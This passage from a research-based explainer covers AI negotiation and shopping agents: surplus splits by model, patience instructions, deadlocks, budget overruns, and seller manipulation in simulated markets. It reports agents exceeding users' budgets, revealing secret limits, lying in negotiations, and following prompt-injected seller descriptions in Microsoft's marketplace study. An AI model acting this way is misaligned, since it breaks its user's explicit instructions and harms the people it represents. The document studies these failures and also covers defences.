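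The models differed much more in how they divided the surplus than in how much of it they realised. The table shows the buyer's average share when both sides used the same model.

| Provider | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% | 50% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 91% | 67% | 53% | 70% |

Suppose buyers and sellers sign 10,000 contracts, each with a surplus of $100. If all the agents behaved like the average OpenAI model here, buyers would get $400,000 of the $1 million total. They would get $500,000 with the average Google model and $700,000 with the average Qwen model. Switching every agent from the average OpenAI model to the average Qwen model would therefore move $300,000 from sellers to buyers.

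The gap is even wider for the flagship models. After accounting for unrealised surplus, markets running on GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max would create about $982,000, $998,000 and $987,000 respectively. Buyers would get about $370,000 in the GPT-5.2 market and about $900,000 in the Qwen3-Max market.

A firm with only a few contracts would have trouble noticing this, because the buyer's share varied a lot between contracts, with a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points across the core experiment.

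It's less clear that a company's models share these biases. OpenAI is lowest and Qwen highest in every tier, which is fairly good evidence of a family pattern. But one extreme model raises Qwen's average a lot, to 70%, and Qwen's three models differ from each other more than the three companies' averages do. Among the baseline models, the gap between OpenAI and Qwen is only 13 points.

Liang and Xu also changed the game to test whether the biases would persist. In three of their four core settings, the two sides had different discount factors. Two of those three favoured sellers, so buyers playing the equilibrium strategy would have averaged 45% rather than 50%. When both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, OpenAI's buyers got 32%, Google's 51% and Qwen's 70%. Without discounting, they got 40%, 49% and 73%.

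The flagships also behaved about the same when they could send only numbers. Qwen3-Max buyers' share was 91% with or without messages, so persuasive language doesn't explain why it was so large. GPT-4o-mini was much less stable. Its buyers' share rose from 40% to 64% without messages, and to 67% when Liang and Xu kept the messages but doubled the retail price. A firm that tested GPT-4o-mini in one kind of contract would therefore have learned little about how it would bargain in another.

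Liang and Xu could not determine what causes the biases, though training data, human feedback and safety training could all contribute. Buyers and sellers also had somewhat different instructions, so a model may favor one side partly because of how it responds to the wording. Liang and Xu expect the exact shares to change with each new model version, and newer models have already replaced the flagships they tested. The more durable finding is that models of nearly equal efficiency can divide the same surplus very differently.

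### When the two sides use different models

In another 1,440 negotiations, the three flagship models bargained with one another. Together with the core experiment, these negotiations give the buyer's share for every pairing.

| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

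When two different models swapped roles, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points. The largest change was between Gemini and Qwen, where the buyer got 79% when Gemini bought from Qwen and 61% when Qwen bought from Gemini.

Qwen3-Max is the strongest buyer in Liang and Xu's table, getting a larger share from any given seller than the other two buyers do. Liang and Xu rank Gemini-3-Pro first against other companies' models, with an average of 67%, compared with 60% for Qwen3-Max. That comparison is unfair to Qwen because Gemini's average includes its negotiations with Qwen3-Max, by far the weakest seller, and Qwen's doesn't. Qwen3-Max's negotiations as a buyer are long, though, at 4.1 rounds against GPT-5.2 and 4.7 against Gemini, so it might lose its advantage where delay is expensive.

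The 91% in the Qwen3-Max market therefore arises because Qwen buyers push hard and Qwen sellers also give way. Liang and Xu found that Qwen3-Max sellers tended to respond passively, offering their costs plus a margin. In a mixed market, sellers using other models would resist Qwen's buyers, and buyers using other models would exploit its sellers, but neither happens when everyone uses Qwen.

The table can also be used to work out who would switch models, an analysis researchers do with programmed agents. If buyers and sellers choose separately and care only about their share, none of the three single-model markets is stable. Buyers in the GPT-5.2 market could raise their share from 38% to 59% by switching to Qwen3-Max, and sellers in the Qwen3-Max market could raise theirs from 9% to 41% by switching to GPT-5.2. The market would settle with buyers using Qwen3-Max and sellers using GPT-5.2,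 which gives buyers 59%.

People who buy as often as they sell, and use one agent for both, would all end up with Gemini-3-Pro. In a market of GPT-5.2 users, someone who switched to it would average 56% across the two roles, compared with 50% for everyone else. In a market of Qwen3-Max users, they would average 59%. Nobody could gain by leaving a Gemini market, since GPT-5.2 would average 44% there and Qwen3-Max 41%. However, the switch gains users nothing once everyone has made it. This exercise covers three models and one game, but it shows that a market can stay mixed when buyers and sellers specialise, even if users who do both would all choose the same model.

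Different models reached a deal in all 1,440 negotiations, and each pair realised at least 95% of the surplus on average. Most of the lost surplus came from negotiations in which Qwen3-Max was the seller. By contrast, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports higher deal rates between models of the same family than between models of different families, with GPT-4o-mini as the exception. Its explanation is that similar training may produce compatible negotiating styles. The two results can both be right, because that study simulated purchases in several kinds of market, including monopolies, where deals were harder to reach. In Liang and Xu's game, the flagship models always reached a deal, so greater compatibility could not have raised the deal rate.

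When stronger and weaker models from one company bargained, the stronger model did better, as in Anthropic's office market. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer got 42%. Upgrading only the buyer to GPT-5.2 raised this to 52%, and upgrading only the seller lowered it to 35%. Upgrading both gave the buyer 38%, close to the original split. The pattern doesn't extend to models from different companies, since Qwen3-Max, a flagship model, lost badly as a seller.

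### Telling an agent to be patient

A buyer who can't change the seller's model can still change their own agent's instructions, for example by telling the agent that it has plenty of time.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how patience affects bargaining when both sides know everything about each other. In his model, two people take turns proposing how to split a pie. The one who proposes first has discount factor d1, and the other has d2. Ray (2006) proves in *Binding Agreements I* that only one division is possible if both people reason perfectly.

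The result follows from asking what each person could get by waiting. Let *x* be the first person's share when they propose, and *y* the second person's share when they propose. The second person will accept an offer only if it is worth at least as much as refusing and getting *y* a round later, so the first person offers exactly that much: 1 − *x* = d2·*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = d1·*x*. Solving the two equations gives

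first proposer's share = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

If both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 53%. The extra 3 percentage points are the advantage of going first. If only the first proposer's factor rises to 0.99, their share rises to 0.1/0.109, or 92%. The other side loses ten times as much as the first proposer from each round of waiting, so it accepts the remaining 8% rather than wait. If the other side's factor also rises to 0.99, the first proposer's share falls to 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%.

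| First proposer's factor | Second person's factor | First proposer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% |

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices. Human negotiators can't easily choose their patience, though, because it depends on how much they need the deal. Liang and Xu distinguish how much delay actually hurts the user from the patience in an AI agent's instructions, which the user can set freely.

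Telling an AI agent to ignore delays that hurt its user is similar to hiring a negotiator whose preferences differ from one's own, a tactic economists studied long before AI agents. *Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones, 1989) models two parties who each choose a negotiator strategically. In a leading case, both hire negotiators whose tastes differ from their own. In Segendorff's *Delegation of Bargaining and Power*, two parties bargaining over a public good both appoint agents who care relatively little about it, and the option to delegate harms at least one of the parties.

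Liang and Xu's agents did respond to patience, but much less than theory predicts. Both sides knew both discount factors.

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

Under Rubinstein's formula, a buyer whose discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.7 should have lost half of their share, but on average these buyers lost nothing. The agents seem to have started from an even split and adjusted it only when one side was in a great hurry. Raising a user's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 would therefore probably gain them far less than the 39 points the formula predicts.

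Liang and Xu call patience the strongest driver of the division, accounting for 90% of the explained variation. But the factors they analysed explain only 15% of the total variation, and they don't include which company made the model. Going from the least to the most favourable patience setting raised the buyer's share by 31 points, while switching both sides from GPT-5.2 to Qwen3-Max in the core experiment raised it by 53.

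Asking for maximum patience was not always the best choice either. Liang and Xu compared instructed factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 while keeping the other side at 0.9. When the user's real factor was 0.9, the honest instruction was best for sellers with all nine models, but for buyers with only four. With the other five, buyers did better by telling the agent to be less patient than they really were, gaining as much as $278 a contract with GPT-4o-mini. Depending on the model, hurrying made deals more likely, quicker or better. When the real factor was 0.7, sellers using seven of the nine models did best by exaggerating their patience. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of the three settings after seeing the results.

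### If both sides ask for patience

By Rubinstein's formula, agents split the surplus about as evenly when everyone tells them to be patient as when nobody does. The experiments support part of this, since one side's advantage from greater patience disappears when the other side is equally patient. A buyer with a patience level of 0.9 gets 71% of the surplus from a seller at 0.4, but only 52% from a seller also at 0.9. The same happens to a seller's advantage over a hurried buyer.

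Liang and Xu didn't test the full sequence, in which both sides start out equally impatient, one becomes more patient and then the other follows. Their test of instructed patience changed only one side's discount factor at a time, and they left for future work the case where both users choose strategically. The closest evidence is the version without discounting, which resembles unlimited patience on both sides. Buyers got 54% in that version, compared with 52% when both factors were 0.9, and the difference could be due to chance.

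When both agents are equally patient, the effects of their patience cancel out, but the model's own bias remains. OpenAI agents still favoured sellers, and Qwen agents still favoured buyers.

Patience on both sides may also waste time. In Rubinstein's model, perfectly rational parties agree in the first round however patient they are, so there is no delay even if both users make their agents more patient. The AI agents took 0.63 rounds longer without discounting than with both discount factors at 0.9. If their users really lost 10% of a deal's value per round, the extra waiting would lose them about 6% of that value and give neither side an advantage. If rounds take seconds and no rival is waiting, the loss is close to zero.

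Real users would also have to convince the other side that they are patient. In the experiments, each agent knew the other's discount factor. In an open market, any agent can claim it can wait indefinitely, and if most of them do, the claim won't be very believable. Liang and Xu haven't tested what happens when patience is hidden.

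## Simulated consumer purchases with deadlock and overspending

Liang and Xu found that the supply-contract agents, which had every formula they needed, reached a deal in nearly all of their negotiations. Agents that shop for consumers have been less dependable. Stanford HAI describes a simulated sale in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the phone, going $400 over budget.

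The sale comes from a 2025 experiment by Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and colleagues, in which AI agents haggled over electronics, vehicles and property. The team tested nine models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, V3 and R1 from DeepSeek, and two small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

### Five budgets for one car

Each negotiation was about one real product, and both agents knew its retail price. Only the buyer's agent knew the budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale price, which a language model had estimated from the retail price and the product's specifications. The seller's agent had instructions never to go below the wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had instructions never to go over budget. Negotiations could last up to 30 rounds.

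The team gave the buyer five different budgets for each product. The budgets for a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale price of $21,596 are as follows.

| Budget | Rule | Amount | Can both sides gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120% of retail | $32,394 | Yes |
| Retail | Retail price | $26,995 | Yes |
| Mid | Halfway between wholesale and retail | $24,296 | Yes |
| Wholesale | Wholesale price | $21,596 | No, they can only break even |
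| Low | 80% of wholesale | $17,277 | No |

In two fifths of the negotiations, there was nothing to gain from a deal. The team included the low budget to test whether agents could refuse one.

Every model bargained with every other model and with a copy of itself, in both roles. Each pairing negotiated over 50 products at five budgets, for 250 negotiations per pairing and 20,250 in total.

### Talks that nobody ends

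Talks that reached round 30 without a decision counted as deadlocks.

Suppose a buyer's agent has $17,277 for the Camry. The seller's agent starts at $26,995, comes down in steps to $21,596 and states that it can't go lower. The buyer's agent has already reached the top of its budget, so it praises the car, mentions its tight budget and asks for a little more off. The seller's agent thanks it for its interest and repeats $21,596. The agents then repeat these two messages, slightly reworded, until the conversation reaches its maximum length. Pei's team read the transcripts and found that in most deadlocks, the buyer kept pressing for a discount after the seller had named its minimum.

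The instructions help explain why neither agent stops. The buyer's agent must get the lowest possible price, and asking again always looks like a way to do that. It must also reject offers it can't afford, but it can make another request after each rejection. The seller's agent must close a sale without going below cost, and it has no instruction about when to give up on a customer.

The experiment's software made this worse. After each exchange, another model classified the buyer's latest message as an acceptance, a rejection or a wish to continue. Only the buyer's messages could therefore end the talks, even if the seller's agent firmly refused. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a later test, avoids this problem by letting either side walk away.

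Deadlocks were most common when weak models, especially Qwen2.5-7B, had low budgets. Because the budgets were low, no deal would have benefited both sides in most of these cases, so the deadlocks wasted computing time but no surplus. They would do more harm in a market where the buyer could have been negotiating with a cheaper seller instead.

### Breaking the user's limits

Two of the team's other measures count deals that break an explicit instruction. The out-of-budget rate is the share of all negotiations in which the buyer's agent agrees to pay more than its budget. The out-of-wholesale rate is the share in which the seller's agent agrees to a price below cost.

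| Model | Over budget, as buyer | Below cost, as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate the risk for people with little money. All the overspending happened with the three budgets below the retail price, where the rate was about 20% with Qwen2.5-7B and 5% with o3. Selling below cost was also most common in low-budget negotiations. Qwen2.5-7B did it in almost 18.5% of them, and o4-mini did it only in those negotiations.

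A single deal can exceed the buyer's budget and still fall below the seller's cost. If the buyer with a $17,277 budget pays $20,000 for the Camry, the buyer overspends by $2,723 and the seller loses $1,596. If the budget reflects what the car is worth to the buyer, their combined loss is $4,319.

Models that negotiated well did not necessarily follow instructions. The strongest negotiator, o3, overspent more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Better negotiators did have fewer failures overall, with a correlation of −0.67, but that figure covers only six models and could be due to chance.

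### Paying more than the shop price

Some buyers' agents with high budgets paid more than the retail price, even though both sides knew that price. This happened with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models, but not with the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 or o4-mini.

Overpayment usually happened because the seller's agent asked early on how much the buyer could spend, the buyer's agent told it, and the seller's agent then aimed for that number. A buyer with $32,394 to spend on the Camry could end up paying $30,000 for a car on sale elsewhere for $26,995. That price is within the buyer's budget, so a check on the budget alone would not catch the overpayment.

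Pei's team also reports that agents with generous budgets settled too early. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Part of this gap exists because staying within a tighter budget can require a larger discount. A buyer with the mid budget of $24,296 needs at least 10% off to buy the Camry within budget, while a buyer with the high budget can accept any discount or none. To measure how much harder the agents with smaller budgets bargained, the team would have had to compare the agents' offers as well as their final prices.

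### Strong agents against weak ones

To measure the financial cost of using a weak model, the team chose DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared the seven pairings below on 39 cases in which all of them had reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
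| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

The 14% is lost revenue, although the team and Stanford HAI both describe it as lost profit. The loss of profit is much larger. The Camry's seller makes about $3,750 at a 6.1% discount and about $700, or 81% less, at a 17.4% discount. Margins vary by product, but a retailer's profit will nearly always fall by a larger percentage than its prices.

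The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the choice of buyer changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the choice of seller changed it by up to 14.9 points. If that holds for newer models, shops have more to gain from a better agent than their customers do, and they can spread its cost over many more sales.

### A million purchases

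Suppose everyone in a market shops through DeepSeek-V3, which overspent in 0.53% of negotiations. Someone who makes ten negotiated purchases a year would have about a 95% chance of never going over budget that year, and would probably blame a single bad purchase on bad luck. But in a million negotiations with the same mix of budgets, 5,300 would end over budget. At an average of $50 each, the overspending would total $265,000. These losses don't average out, because an agent that exceeds its budget always pays too much.

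The smaller losses from using a weak model add up to more over many purchases. If buyers overpay by 2% on an average purchase of $200, they lose $4 each time, or $4 million over a million purchases. Like the participants in Anthropic's office market, few buyers would notice. Practical Ecommerce warns that a merchant may also be slow to notice its purchasing agent slightly overpaying suppliers.

Ordinary software outside the model could prevent the dramatic failures:

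- The kind of program that can block loss-making supply contracts can also enforce a shopper's budget.
- The same program compares the price with the retail price, which would catch the $30,000 Camry.
- The program keeps the budget to itself and gives the negotiating model only a target price. The model can't leak a number it doesn't have.
- If the other side repeats its final offer three times, the program makes the agent accept it or leave.

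The last rule can make a buyer walk away from a possible deal, because a seller who claims to have reached its minimum may be bluffing.

Some agents already check with their users before exceeding a limit. In one negotiation that Pan and colleagues published, a user had authorised an agent to go as high as $42. When the other side asked for $43, the agent consulted its user before going over. But the model chose to ask, and another model might not, whereas a program enforcing the limit would stop the deal every time.

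None of these checks would recover the $4 million, because a buyer who pays $204 for something a better agent would have bought for $200 has still stayed within budget and paid less than the retail price.

### Fixed habits in the models of 2025

Two other studies from 2025 suggested that models had a more basic problem than breaking limits, because they bargained by habit and took little account of their users' situations.

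*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people negotiating over a house. The seller would accept at least $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini each typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. In a market of 1,000 such sales, switching from people to GPT-4.1-mini would move about $5 million from sellers to buyers.

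The buyers' agents served their users well by opening at $225,000, though Shah and colleagues criticise them for it. The sellers' agents failed, often by revealing their minimum price early, against instructions.

The researchers then gave one or both sides a strong or weak alternative to the deal and varied the time pressure. GPT-4o-mini agents given a description of the house settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, although these changes should have moved the price. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 even when the buyer had the stronger position. Removing the description often changed prices more than changing which side had the stronger position. With these models, a seller with another offer would have gained little by telling their agent about it.

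The models also used fewer tactics. GPT-4.1-nano opened ambitiously and then conceded gradually in half of its negotiations, compared with 18% for people. People most often listened and asked questions (30%), an approach every model used less than 5% of the time.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had its own bargaining pattern, although the researchers had expected strong models to behave alike if better reasoning led to rational bargaining. When copies of Claude bargained with each other, sellers did better if the surplus was below about 50 and buyers did better above that. With Gemini, the switch came at about 65. A market with a surplus of 60 would therefore favour buyers if it ran on Claude and sellers if it ran on Gemini.

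Sellers' opening offers clustered at round numbers, especially 50, although their costs ranged from 20 to 40. This helps sellers by hiding their costs from buyers, but a buyer that knows the habit can plan for it.

Ríos and colleagues also report that the first offer strongly predicted the final price, with correlations of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. They interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. This evidence is weak because they rescaled both the first offer and the final price using the same two reservation values. If every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 45, the rescaled prices would still rise and fall together as the reservation values varied, even though the first offer had no influence. Assigning first offers at random would show whether they affect the final price.

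### What newer models do better

Pei's team found that larger Qwen2.5 models got better deals than smaller ones, and that negotiating skill rose with scores on a test of general knowledge. Shah and colleagues concluded that better models don't negotiate better, but their four models are a poor test of this because all are small and OpenAI released them within about a year of each other.

The best evidence on the next generation of models comes from Zhu, Cui and colleagues in *PieArena* (February 2026). They ran more than 25,000 negotiations between 13 models, using cases from business-school courses, and had MBA students play some of the same kinds of case. In a property sale where only the price was negotiated, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%. In a job negotiation with several issues, students who had just been coached took 53.8% against GPT-5 with extra planning software,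 but the difference was not statistically significant.

Models still varied a lot in capability. In another job negotiation, pairs of students realised 87% of the possible surplus. Without the planning software, pairs of GPT-5 agents realised 96%, pairs of GPT-4.1 agents 81% and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80%. The software raised Opus to 90% and GPT-5 to 97%, so a model's weak result may partly reflect the lack of a planning step.

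The newer models have mostly stopped accepting deals that are worse than walking away. Most of the 13 avoided them in at least 99% of cases, and the worst, ERNIE-4.5, in 95%. Arithmetic improved even more, with GPT-5.2 calculating the value of its deals correctly every time and GPT-4.1 only 5.4% of the time. But Zhu and colleagues selected their models partly by giving them a negotiation with no possible deal and dropping those that didn't reliably walk away, so the results reveal little about the models that failed that test.

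Small models may still overspend often. Wizwand's leaderboard *Negotiation vs GPT-5.4 High Reasoning Seller on Standard Held-Out Test Set* (2026) lists a "price overshoot rate" of 0% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, 1.6% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 32.4% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The Qwen3 model's rate fell to 0% after it was trained for the task. The leaderboard gives little detail about the test, so these figures are only a rough guide.

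Zhu and colleagues tested only talks between two parties, and a seller's agent on a busy marketplace would have a harder task. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller that negotiates with several buyers at once, doesn't know their budgets and has a limited number of turns. The seller has to use some of those turns to find out which buyer would pay most, so an agent that does well in one-to-one talks may not do as well with several buyers.

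*PieArena* also found faults that have little to do with bargaining skill. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid final record of the deal only 68% of the time, and it often failed because it added an explanation to an otherwise correct form. A developer could fix this easily, but until then every business using that model with software that requires a valid record would lose deals in the same way. Lying is harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in 50% of price negotiations and 23% of negotiations over several issues, and agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the surplus.

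Deadlock has become rare in at least one setting. In *E-Commerce Bench* (August 2026), 18 models each ran a simulated online shop for a year and bargained with suppliers. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal, and in 72 of those the agent was the one that refused. However, the models never returned to 10.9% of the negotiations they opened, which leaves a supplier waiting much as a deadlock does. Sixteen of the 18 models also made poor use of what they had learned about a supplier. When they bought the same item again, they paid more than they would have if the prices they had already won had come in random order.

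## Microsoft's simulated marketplace and the exploitation of shared biases

Most of the experiments so far paired the agents in advance. In an open market, an agent also has to find sellers, decide which to contact and choose among their offers, and sellers can try to influence it at every step. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, that covers the whole process.

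### How the market works

Agents for up to 100 customers shop among agents for 300 businesses. The customers want either Mexican food or a contractor, depending on the version of the simulation. Each customer asks for one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a directory that shows only names and descriptions. It then messages businesses to ask about prices and extras, receives proposals and pays for one.

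The customer's gain from a purchase is:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. If the items cost $20 on average, the right order is worth $40, and a customer who gets it for $18 gains $22. A customer who pays $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they wanted loses the full $18, which is harsh, since a real diner would still get a meal.

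Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains. It leaves out what the businesses gain, so it isn't a measure of efficiency.

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with four simple rules:

- pick any business that sells the items, at random
- pick the cheapest business that sells the items, ignoring the extras
- pick at random among businesses that meet every requirement
- pick the cheapest business that meets every requirement, which gives the highest possible welfare

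The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20b from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and two small Qwen3 models from Alibaba. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

### More search results, worse choices

In the "perfect search" condition, each agent received the three businesses that best matched its customer's request. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. They could get the information they needed by asking, and they chose well among good options.

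With ordinary search, agents wrote their own queries and got pages of ten results. The proprietary models still beat the two rules that ignore extras, but they did not beat a random choice among fully suitable businesses. The performance of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, fell more when search got harder. Qwen3-14b did badly even with perfect search. It sometimes stopped before paying or bought from several businesses without comparing them.

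The researchers then varied how many search results the agents saw. In the restaurant market, increasing the number from three to 100 lowered consumer welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may not indicate how it would shop with more reasoning.

Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, but some of these models picked worse ones from the longer list, even though a careful shopper could ignore the extra options. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on the list, but its results didn't improve. Bansal and colleagues suggest that talking to more unsuitable businesses fills the agent's working memory and makes an early proposal more likely to come from a poor match. They think their own design choices may also have contributed.

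### The first proposal usually wins

The agents tended to accept early proposals from poor matches. To test the first of two kinds of order effect, the researchers listed three identical businesses in different orders and counted how often agents bought from each position. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the three positions about equally often, while Qwen3-4B chose the last one 57% of the time in the restaurant market and 67% in the contractor market.

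For the second, they counted purchases by the order in which proposals arrived, and every model had a strong bias. Agents accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and the third rarely. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. In some conditions GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage that is well below the reported range.

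The phrase "over quality" probably claims too much. If the competing proposals were as similar as the businesses in the listing test, an agent lost nothing by taking the first, and the result doesn't show how much better a later offer would have to be to win. The samples may also have been small, since 60% and 13.3% would fit 9 and 2 choices out of 15.

Still, an agent that pays before other offers arrive can't benefit from them. Suppose restaurants' prices for the same meal are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 and $20. An agent that takes the first offer pays $15 on average, while one that waits for three offers and takes the cheapest pays $12.50. Over a million meals, taking the first offer would cost customers an extra $2.5 million.

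Customers could lose more than that if sellers adapt to the agents' behavior. If most agents buy from whoever answers first, a restaurant gains many more customers by answering a second sooner than by cutting its price. Restaurants would then spend money on faster replies, and prices could drift up towards the most that agents will accept. Once every restaurant was equally fast, all of them would have paid for faster systems without gaining customers. The simulation can't show whether this would happen, because its businesses never learned from past sales.

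### False claims and injected instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let a business put manipulative text in its description. They tried false credentials, invented popularity and reviews, alarming claims about competitors, and a milder and a stronger form of prompt injection, the technique Inject+Voss used in the MIT competition. They counted how many of three possible payments the business received.

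Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation attempts. In most conditions, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the manipulator less than one payment on average, although Gemini gave it 1.6 under the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B were much easier to manipulate. Injected instructions often diverted all of their payments, and false credentials and invented popularity also worked well on GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B.

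These results suggest that better models had mostly solved the problem by late 2025, but ordinary sales talk still misled models in later tests. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that adding popularity claims to products lowered the accuracy of every model's shopping choices by 18.5% to 24.5%. In a different recommendation task, claims of prestigious affiliations lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 32.5%.

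Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such claims are worth in money. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence of sales talk to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They tested six kinds of sentence. At equal prices, the model chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for every kind, so counting wins alone would have rated them about the same. Their value, however, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. On $100 headphones, a seller could charge $1.60 more with the weakest and $21.40 more with the strongest before losing the advantage.

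Responding to a sales claim can be reasonable, since a product that sells well may be better. But one of the largest premiums came from stating the same customer return rate in a more flattering way, which gives the buyer no new information. The test mainly used GPT-4o, so the exact premiums are probably out of date.

### Why sellers gain more from a shared bias

Sellers have more reason to look for a bias in shopping agents when many shoppers' agents share it. Suppose a seller with 100,000 customers would have to spend $10,000 on research to find a weakness worth $5 per purchase. If 1% of the customers each make one purchase through an agent with that weakness, the seller makes $5,000 from it, which is less than the research cost. If all of them do, the seller makes $500,000. A shared bias can also send many buyers to one supplier at once, a problem researchers have studied in simulated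 freight markets.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) shows how much sellers could learn about a model from its choices. Kireyev had 28 models choose among real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks. Five small models picked the first hotel listed 88–100% of the time, whatever it cost, so a booking site could sell these models' users almost any room by listing it first. The stronger models didn't do this, but each had its own preferences. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, chose rooms averaging $393.

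GPT-5.4 also favoured one hotel chain, Wyndham. Kireyev's estimates, adjusted for neighbourhood, imply that it would choose a Wyndham hotel over an otherwise equal independent one about 77% of the time. A mix of models would cancel out some of these preferences, since different models favoured different chains. Using several models from one company might work just as well, because their brand preferences were no more alike than those of models from different companies.

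Platforms and sellers can both profit from such biases. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a market where both exploit them, and cites a test in which AI shoppers picked products from the top half of the page 77% of the time.

The best argument for shoppers sharing one model is that its developer can fix a bias for all of them at once, which isn't possible when each shopper has different weaknesses. But the developer has to find the bias first, and a seller that has found one has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

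### What an agent reveals about its user

A seller may also be able to work out the most each user would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones on behalf of people whose maximum prices ranged from $50 to $500. In one condition, they gave the agent the maximum as a number and told it to keep the number secret. In the other, they gave it only a description of the person, for example as a consultant who travels a lot. A second model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and guessed the maximum.

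For each extra dollar the person would pay, the guess rose by a full dollar with the description but only 21 cents with the number. Individual guesses were still rough, off by an average of $48 with the description and $92 with the number. Removing every mention of the person's job, lifestyle and possessions from the transcripts made little difference, because the agent's questions and how it weighed its options still revealed roughly what the person would pay.

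The advice to hide a user's budget from the negotiating model doesn't guarantee that the budget stays private, because an agent that knows enough about the user to shop well can still reveal it. Alavi and Nozari argue that better instructions can't fix this. They suggest options such as an intermediary that makes its users anonymous, though this would lose some personalisation.

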